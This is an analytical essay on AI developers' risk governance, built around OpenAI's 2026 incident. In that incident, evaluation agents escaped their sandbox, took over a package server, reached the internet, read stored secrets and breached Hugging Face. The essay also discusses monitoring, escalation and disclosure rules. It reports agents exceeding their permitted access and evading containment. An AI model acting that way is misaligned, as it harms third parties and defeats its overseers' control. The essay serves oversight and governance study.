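A common register could have helped most with the decision to restart. Staff had two days to make it, and because the evaluations were already halted, waiting longer would have done little harm beyond the delay. Anyone who looked up earlier entries for the same server might have found the observation from May. That would have worked only if the team had recorded it as a risk, not just as odd agent behaviour, and if someone had been required to check the register before approving the restart. Under a federated arrangement, the entry could easily have stayed on the team's own list, because a few notes on a package server would not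 have seemed serious enough to escalate.

A register might also have shown a pattern of agents finding unauthorised ways to work together. In April, a group of OpenAI's agents was supposed to complete a workbook with local files but had trouble sharing them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The notes in May and the network activity in June fit the same pattern. It is unclear when OpenAI learned about the April case, so staff may not have been able to connect it with the others in time.

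Evaluation staff might also have been able to tell the security team which runs to watch. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. The experts who built it had speculated that a few might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI worked out these figures only during its investigation. To warn the security team, evaluation staff would have needed to count the unsolved tasks earlier, and one of the two groups would have needed to realise that very persistent agents with impossible tasks were likely to try to get out.

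### The alert on June 27

The June 27 alert reached people whose job was to respond, unlike the observation in May. The monitoring tool had detected a sweep of network ports, in which a program checks many possible connections to see which are open, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have expected agents taking a hacking test to probe any network they could see. If most alerts from such tests are harmless, stopping a run for every alert would leave few tests completed. Agents had already gained administrator access the previous evening, but nobody discovered this until July 5.

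The observation from May would have made the June alert look more serious. A port sweep by sealed-off agents is a nuisance, but it is a likely step towards an escape if the agents have recently reached the internet without permission. An integrated register could have given the responders that context, but it could also have misled them. If somebody had scored agent escapes as unlikely a few months earlier, the entry would have supported the decision to carry on, much as the British government's list falsely reassured planners about diseases other than influenza.

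OpenAI made a similar misjudgement when it restarted the evaluations on July 7. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and they judged the danger by whether the server was fixed. As far as OpenAI reports, nobody asked why the agents had sought the access or whether they would seek it again. Those are questions for alignment researchers, so having one in the meeting would have been more useful here than an entry in a shared risk register.

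OpenAI has been inconsistent about how far to blame itself. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter article published the same day, it conceded a mistake by writing that they "should have".

### Who could stop a run

The evidence that unclear authority contributed to the incident is weaker. OpenAI does not report that anyone wanted to stop the evaluation but lacked permission. It says the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, whereas Axios wrote that they "determined" this. If the staff only advised, OpenAI has not identified who made the decision. The best evidence that authority was unclear is the company's later promise to clarify who may pause a run.

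On July 19, responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. They may have spent most of that time working out what was going on. At 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys for internal systems, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them.

Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down every workload that used the family of research models behind the attack, but they later found another version running and shut it down on July 29.

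A risk register would not have solved these problems. The owner of a register entry is responsible for a risk over months and may be asleep when the alert comes, so the company also needs a named person on each shift who can halt a run without asking permission. To stop every copy of a model, the company needs an accurate inventory of which models are running and where. It could link that inventory to its risk register, but staff would have to update the inventory far more often than the register.

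### Periodic review and live escalation

How much a shared list helps depends on how often people read it. The table lists four events from OpenAI's timeline and how long after each one something happened that earlier action might have prevented. It also shows the chance that a regular review would have fallen within that period, assuming the listed event was equally likely to occur at any point between two reviews.

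| Event | What followed | Time between | Weekly review | Monthly review | Quarterly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the message board (May 26) | Evaluations restart (July 7) | 42 days | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Responders investigate an alert (June 27) | Evaluations restart (July 7) | 10 days | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers (July 11) | 3.2 days | 46% | 11% | 4% |
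| A new alert (July 19) | Agents read OpenAI's stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These percentages are generous, because they apply only if someone had entered the event and the reviewers understood it. On July 8, no one had noticed the event, so no one could have entered it.

A monthly review would have been frequent enough for the first warning but far too infrequent for the last. Live escalation sends a warning to a particular person, who has to answer it immediately. That person has little time to look for context, which the responders lacked on June 27. The register is therefore useful during an emergency mainly as a reference. An alert about a server could automatically bring up every earlier entry that mentions it, including those from other teams.

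### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong is partly organisational. It acknowledged that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to them can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. It decided to add a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, one of its two existing incident plans. An escaped agent should then come under the safety plan whoever notices it, though OpenAI does not describe how the protocol fits with its cybersecurity plan.

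In the August documents, OpenAI lists some future steps under the heading "Changes made", so the table separates the measures by their status on August 26.

| Measure | Purpose | Status on August 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Detects signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security | Required for tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; still expanding to other work |
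| Emergency paging | Calls staff at any hour about the most severe alerts; they may end the experiment | In use |
| 30 minutes to notify | Gets concerning activity to security and research staff quickly | A goal |
| 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | Leads to a pause if staff cannot do so in time | Expected of responders |
| Severity triggers | Define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they respond | In development |
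| Named response teams | Specify who must take part | Planned |
| Decision rights | Specify who may pause a run, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties and approve a restart | Planned |
| Company-wide tools for halting evaluations | Stop all runs of one type at once | In development |
| Automatic termination | Ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page | In development |

The measures in use detect problems and alert people. Most of the measures to establish who takes part and who decides were still to come. In November, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, groups the company's protections by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close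 monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

The first 30-minute rule limits how long a notification can take to go out after the monitoring system finds something. The second starts when staff receive a page, and requires them to stop the run unless they can show that the alert is false. On June 27 responders let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under this new rule they would have had to stop it, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

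However, the second rule applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI's example is a violation of a critical security boundary, and it is debatable whether a port sweep inside a research network qualifies. That depends on the severity triggers, which were still in development. If they are set too high, an alert like the one in June would again lead to an investigation but no pause. The planned list of behaviours looks promising because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had found, as well as attempts to get past boundaries.

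Under the rule, if the monitoring tool had paged staff at 12:03 on July 19 and they had been unable to rule out a real problem, they would have paused the evaluation by 12:33. Even if the page had come half an hour later, they would have paused it more than an hour and a half before agents read the stored secrets.

The staff time the rule takes depends on how many alerts are false. As an invented example, suppose the monitors review 20,000 runs a day and wrongly rate one in 1,000 as severe. Staff would receive 20 false pages a day. If each took the full half-hour, they would spend 10 hours a day investigating them, and researchers would start asking them to give the all-clear sooner. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate in the technical report, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff can keep following the rule.

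OpenAI expects safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem, but it does not explain what happens if the security team thinks the alert is real and the research team is sure it is not. The planned decision rights should settle this, preferably by letting any one of the three teams pause the run.

### The claim of more than a day's warning

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because agents were back on the internet about three days before the breach. Many also wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. One described the group's activity as hacking infrastructure and decided not to join in.

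But OpenAI tested the claim on an incident it already understood. The company writes that during its investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the July incident is an easier test than a new incident would be. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result.

Monitoring may also work less well on later models, and some of OpenAI's internal agents could already suppress monitoring alerts. The Associated Press reports that California's Attorney General has cited later OpenAI research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

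An extra day of warning is also modest compared with the warnings OpenAI already had. The May observation came 46 days before the break-in, and the June alert 14 days before. In those cases, with a better monitor, the company would mainly have learned something that some of its staff already knew. The page would have helped because it goes directly to the security team and, if the alert is severe enough, requires someone to act. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in these evaluations.

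### When outsiders find out

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, covers telling people outside the company about warnings that affect them, which is a separate problem from getting a warning to the right colleague. The company released six reports on misbehaviour by its models at the same time.

Once an employee has flagged a possible case, investigators establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, each case goes on one of three tracks:

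- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days
- larger investigations, which have no fixed timetable and may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review

OpenAI has confirmed that the Hugging Face attack would have been a "Large Investigation", according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The company has therefore set itself deadlines for simple cases but none for this kind, which does the most damage to others. There are good reasons for this, since a complicated attack takes longer to understand and early publication can expose unfixed weaknesses. Legal reporting deadlines still apply to some of these cases. OpenAI could also have set a short deadline for telling the affected company and left only the full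 report open-ended. In practice, it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The public heard a day later, and the technical report followed five weeks after that.

The Indian Express reports that the flags go to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The team that saw the message board in May could now report it without first deciding whether it was a risk. However, security leaders were the people who most needed to know on July 5, and press accounts of the framework do not mention a way for flags to reach them. Copying each flag into a common register would be a simple way to inform them.

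One of the six cases happened in October 2025, during a test of how well a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that. OpenAI published the case 11 months later but described the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, so OpenAI may have discovered the episode long after it happened.

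A company can be late to disclose an incident because it was slow to notice it or slow to report it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its agents and one more day to go public, so almost all of the delay was in noticing. Better monitoring would shorten that kind of delay, but it wouldn't help if a company knew about an incident and spent two months debating what to publish. Outsiders can tell the two kinds of delay apart only if the company says when it learned of the incident, as well as when it happened and when it became public. The date the company learned of the incident would be a useful field in any register.

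Before the framework appeared, journalists had reported that OpenAI's agents had written to external websites in breach of safety controls, and critics asked why the company had not disclosed this sooner, according to Gulf News. California also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, IBTimes UK reports. That month, responders at OpenAI decided that the ExploitGym run could continue. If staff knew about both at the time, a common register might have led them to review all agents with a possible route to the internet, not just one server.

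OpenAI warns that the six reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to judge whether the new rules are working.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI was late to report. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest break-in was in April, so the longest delay before disclosure was at least three months, compared with ten days between the start of the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI was quicker partly because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, which gave OpenAI something to compare its own evidence with. A company has no such announcement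 to work from if nobody notices its agents breaking in.

The two companies' problems also differed somewhat. Anthropic attributed its incidents to misconfigured tests, so the people who set up an evaluation could have prevented them with a check beforehand. A register suits that kind of risk well, because an entry can require the same check every time. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about, so no checklist could have included them.

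On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI's pause in training, this shows that a developer can stop work once its leaders are convinced there is a problem, though OpenAI's leaders were convinced only after an attack on another company.

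### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, gives a harsher explanation than poor communication. In his November complaint against OpenAI, he alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, in a statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

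If these allegations are right, the warnings in May and June may have failed because people had little incentive to act on them, and a better risk register would change little. OpenAI's timeline is consistent with that explanation, but also with staff having misunderstood what they saw. Internal messages from June 27 would help to distinguish the two, and the state may obtain them through the lawsuit.

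In its complaint, California also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Some of the gap could come from different definitions or from cases still under investigation. If the figures are correct, though, someone at OpenAI had a list of these cases at least three times as long as the public one.

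OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out, and says it has made an extensive and open effort to understand and address misbehaviour by its models. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new framework, and said the company would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

The state wants a court to order monitoring and secure testing environments, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An order specifying how the company must monitor its tests would matter much more, because OpenAI could no longer change those rules on its own.

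## Whether risk teams should stand apart from model development

A court could order OpenAI to monitor its tests, but OpenAI would still decide whom its safety staff report to. It changed that reporting line in July 2026. Wired first reported the change on July 10, the day before the company's agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises Wired's report on changes to OpenAI's safety leadership. Mia Glaese (Amelia Glaese in some articles), who led alignment research, became vice president of research and safety and took charge of the safety teams. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Glaese.

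Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff. He wrote that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He told Wired that safety staff should influence decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the July change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. In May 2024, OpenAI also closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI said then it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

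The July reorganisation came too late to explain the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were already back on the internet when Wired published. The change also brought safety closer to research rather than to security or legal, so it did little by itself to give the three functions a common view of risk.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in other teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described this as part of a "streamlining" process before its stock market listing. Engadget calls the changes staff cuts, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team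 that assessed catastrophic model risks*, writes that nobody appears to have lost a job.

OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

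Nobody disputes that biological and cyber risks have separate leads. The disagreement is partly about whether three leads under one head of safety still count as a team. For ranking risks, it matters more whether anyone compares the three areas and can move staff between them. Going by OpenAI's account, that person is presumably Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety organisation.

Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, now focuses on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. He may therefore be one of the three leads. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers to a Head of Preparedness, and in its denial the company did not mention anyone in that post.

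The arrangement changed again in October, when Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness, rejoined OpenAI. He will work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that neither man gave Madry's title, so it is unclear whether he will have any authority over the teams that Glaese and Jain run.

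### Why a safety team might want to be close, or separate

A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about a design change while it is still a rough idea. She can suggest a different reward or different training data, and her colleagues know her well enough to take the suggestion seriously. Someone who sees only the finished model can approve, restrict or withhold it, but by then the company has paid to train it. An alignment researcher's questions might also have helped when OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7.

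The argument for independence is that the manager who reviews the same researcher's pay may also have promised the launch she wants to delay. She may then stop raising objections she expects to be overruled, even if nobody tells her to keep quiet.

The head of a risk team also needs resources that people who disagree with her cannot take away. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained when he resigned that it was "struggling for compute", Transformer reports. Having its own name and leaders did not help the team, because other people controlled the computers.

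Finally, if executives reject a warning, the directors may never hear of it unless the person who raised it can go to them directly. *Corporate governance principles for banks* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2015) recommends that a bank's chief risk officer have direct access to the board and no responsibility for a business that earns revenue. It calls combining such jobs "dual-hatting".

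Glaese's job combines roles in a similar way, so OpenAI would probably have to give the independent monitoring role in the EU Code of Practice to someone else, perhaps its Chief Compliance Officer.

A disagreement during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the jobs of leading research and leading safety can conflict. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher on the team working with METR, worried that METR would get too little access. Both positions are reasonable, but Glaese was responsible for both research and safety. If two executives had held those jobs separately, they would have had to argue the matter in front of a third.

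### Risk officers at banks in the financial crisis

The best statistical evidence on independence comes from banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) measured the strength and independence of risk management at about 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies. A company scored higher on their index if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

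The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Companies with a higher index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next.

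Much of this index measures the status of risk staff rather than their separation from other staff. A risk officer can be among the best-paid people in a bank and still report to the chief executive. The study is therefore better evidence for giving risk staff rank and a competent board committee than for moving them to another department. Some banks may also have paid their risk officers well and avoided bad mortgages because they were cautious to begin with.

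In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined whom banks' chief risk officers reported to. Their sample had 372 US banks, but they had details about the risk officer for only some of them. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated or negatively related to performance.

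One plausible explanation is that independent directors are of little use if they hear about risks only from the chief executive. But a board that asks to hear about risks directly may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers studied only one crisis, which hit all the banks at once. A bank's share price, like an insurer's, also doesn't reflect most of the harm to other people.

I would put moderate weight on these results.

 

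### The safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. Safety staff depended for money on the shuttle programme, whose managers they were supposed to check, and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The Board concluded that pressure over cost and schedule could easily influence their judgement without anyone intending it. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but did not raise questions independently.

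Independence alone would not have solved this. The safety contractors in the room where engineers monitored the mission barely knew about the analysis of the foam strike, and an independent team that knew as little would have had nothing to object to. The Board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct charge of the programme's safety staff and fund them separately. It also wanted a stronger integration office inside the programme, so that somebody would consider the shuttle as a whole.

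The Board's other main proposal was an independent technical authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA's list of critical parts shows why. It had 4,222 entries for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 (77%) of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An AI developer's risk register could easily accumulate unreviewed exceptions too if the people who want to launch a model can also mark its risks as accepted.

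This evidence comes from one accident, and the investigators knew how it ended. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without a disaster, which makes the managers' confidence easier to understand. Still, the Board could trace how funding and information affected particular decisions, which the bank studies could not do.

An AI developer could follow the same advice by having safety researchers work inside training teams while someone outside research sets their pay, promotions and share of computing power. Anthropic has gone further by giving METR's staff, whom it does not employ, "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, according to Hindustan Times. This access excludes model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak, so METR may learn late about a design that makes models harder to monitor.

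### Internal auditors at an AI developer

Someone also has to check whether the safety staff are doing good work, and Schuett's 2022 proposal for three lines of defence at AI companies gives that job to internal audit. Schuett (2023) develops the idea in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The auditors would report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and assess whether the company's risk management works. They could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

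An auditor might take ten alerts from past model evaluations, trace each from the monitoring tool to the person who closed it, and ask what that person knew. This check would not require repeating every evaluation. At OpenAI in June, it could have revealed that responders did not know what another team had seen in May.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a December 2025 paper, discusses how to choose what to audit, who does it, how often, and what the auditors may see.

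An audit can cover controls on individual models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. An audit limited to models would have missed OpenAI's package server.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. In-house auditors can more easily learn the company's systems and keep its secrets, but few auditors understand frontier models, and those who do may be friends with the researchers whose work they audit. An outside firm can more easily provide expertise and independence, but it is less familiar with the systems and makes confidentiality harder to maintain.

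It is hard to decide how often to audit because models change so fast. One OpenAI manager oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches in three and a half years, so an annual auditor would find three or four new launches at each visit. Quarterly checks of the riskiest controls, with a full audit once a year, might be a workable compromise.

Deciding how much auditors can see is probably the hardest choice. An auditor who cannot see security weaknesses or dangerous test results has to trust the people being audited, but every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The company could let two auditors who have passed strict security checks read the restricted files and report their conclusions without the details.

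### Friction, capture and a false sense of security

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. Friction is the easiest of these to limit, because an auditor can examine past decisions without delaying the next one. Capture is harder to prevent, because although it helps if the board hires the chief auditor, sets her pay and alone can dismiss her, executives still control much of what she sees day to day.

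Several layers of checking can also duplicate work, and an engineer who answers the same questions from three departments has less time to fix problems. The departments can share evidence and agree on who tests what, but they should not share conclusions too early, because a second check is useful mainly when the people doing it could have disagreed with the first.

British banks are the critics' best example of diffuse responsibility. Many had adopted the three lines of defence model before the financial crisis. In *Changing banking for good*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013) concluded that the system had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities were unclear and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge people who brought in revenue.

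Defenders can reply that these banks formally had lines of defence but lacked the senior risk officers whom Ellul and Yerramilli associated with lower risk. This is partly convincing, but if defenders blame every failure on poor implementation, no failure could count against the lines-of-defence model. A fairer test is whether companies can usually implement it well, and there is little evidence that they can. No study compares AI developers that have an internal audit function with those that don't.

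Schuett argues that developers should adopt established good practice as an obvious first step, even if it proves insufficient. That reasoning justifies hiring half a dozen auditors at a company with thousands of employees, where the cost is relatively small, but not requiring three departments to approve every security fix, because the delay could cause harm.

### A chief risk officer or a committee

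A company that wants an independent view of all its risks can appoint one chief risk officer or form a committee of the heads of safety, security and legal.

| Question | Chief risk officer | Committee of functional heads |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks a tie? | The officer decides; a dispute with research goes to the chief executive or the board | The chair, or the chief executive if the committee cannot agree |
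| Who can stop a run? | The officer or a deputy on call | Any member, a majority or all members, depending on the rule |
| What if one judgement is wrong? | The mistake stands unless someone above the officer notices | Other members may correct it, if they have different information |

The committee's stopping rule makes a large difference. Suppose members make mistakes independently, each failing to recognise a dangerous run 20% of the time and wanting to stop a safe one 10% of the time. These figures are invented.

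| Rule for stopping a run | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three members | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three members | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three members | 48.8% | 0.1% |

A committee that decides by majority vote is less likely than a single officer to stop a safe run or miss a dangerous one, but it needs time to meet. A committee that must be unanimous to stop a run is much worse at catching danger than a single officer.

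Letting any member stop a run catches nearly all the dangerous runs but also stops many safe ones. If 20 of 1,000 runs are dangerous, this rule catches about four more of them than the single officer does and stops about 168 more safe runs, or roughly 44 needless stops for each extra dangerous run caught. At $100,000 a stop, the company would pay $4.4 million to catch each one. That is worth paying if an escape costs $60 million, as in the credential example, and more than about 7% of dangerous runs lead to one.

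The result depends heavily on the members making independent errors. Suppose that each member still misses 20% of dangerous cases overall, but that in 10% of dangerous cases all three miss the danger because they read the same mistaken briefing. The share of dangerous runs that continue under the "any one" rule then rises from 0.8% to about 10%. Three members who get all their information from the research department may therefore be little better at catching danger than two members, or even one.

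The published evidence does not show which arrangement is better. The bank study supports having an officer who reports to the board, while Grace and colleagues found that insurers did best with a cross-functional committee that had a similar reporting line. A company could also have both, with a committee that decides which risk work to fund and an officer who can stop runs.

Restarting a run is usually less urgent than stopping one, so the company can require more agreement to restart. Any one of the three heads might be able to halt a run, but two would have to approve the restart. If research leaders disagree, they could appeal to the chief executive, who would have to record the reasons for the decision and send them to the board.

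### David Robinson's resignation

Such rights help little if people are afraid to use them or too busy to notice when they have reason to. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and oversaw the 12 launches mentioned above, resigned in October 2026. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

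Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and improving safeguards as problems appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures", Asianet Newsable reports. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He also wants them to use the safety expertise of other fields.

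OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused training and held back models that year, but some of the pauses followed incidents, which is close to Robinson's complaint.

Chen and Robinson both said OpenAI was launching models rapidly. Chen concluded that safety staff should move closer to development, while Robinson concluded that the company needed more care and more layers of protection. A new reporting line would not satisfy Robinson if the launch dates stayed the same. Robinson's account is only one person's, and OpenAI disputes its conclusion, but few people were better placed to know what the company finished testing before each launch.

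### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times reports that the company's security team suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. A week before the dismissals, investigators asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal.

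OpenAI says the researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

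The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, which was his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
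- Balesni says he had permission to talk to the outside researcher and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. The proposal asked companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read.
- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem.

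The outside researcher also denies leaking anything to journalists. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR is one of the four outside evaluators with which the company has since reached agreements. OpenAI also had routes for dissent, and Balesni used them to discuss his proposal with colleagues, a senior executive and a board member before he lost his job.

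Other employees may not use those routes now, which is the harder problem. The three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee that their former colleagues had become afraid. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may communicate with auditors. These would also help OpenAI, because an employee who knows which app to use and which documents to withhold is less likely to leak a secret by accident. California's anonymous reporting channel gives less protection to someone in Korbak's position, because few people could have known what he knew about METR's access.

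Banking has a stronger safeguard. The Basel Committee recommends that a bank get its board's approval before removing a chief risk officer, generally disclose the removal publicly, and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. An AI developer could adopt a smaller version for staff who work with outside investigators by requiring written reasons and a board committee's review before a dismissal takes effect. If OpenAI's account is accurate, such a review would have taken a few days and given the remaining staff a reason to believe that account.

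Fear among staff would also distort a risk register. If reported concerns fall from 40 in one quarter to 20 in the next, the company may have become safer, or employees may have decided that reporting is unwise. An internal auditor could compare the figures with automated alerts, which do not depend on employees' willingness to report. If the alerts hold steady while the reports fall by half, the board should ask staff why they are reporting less.
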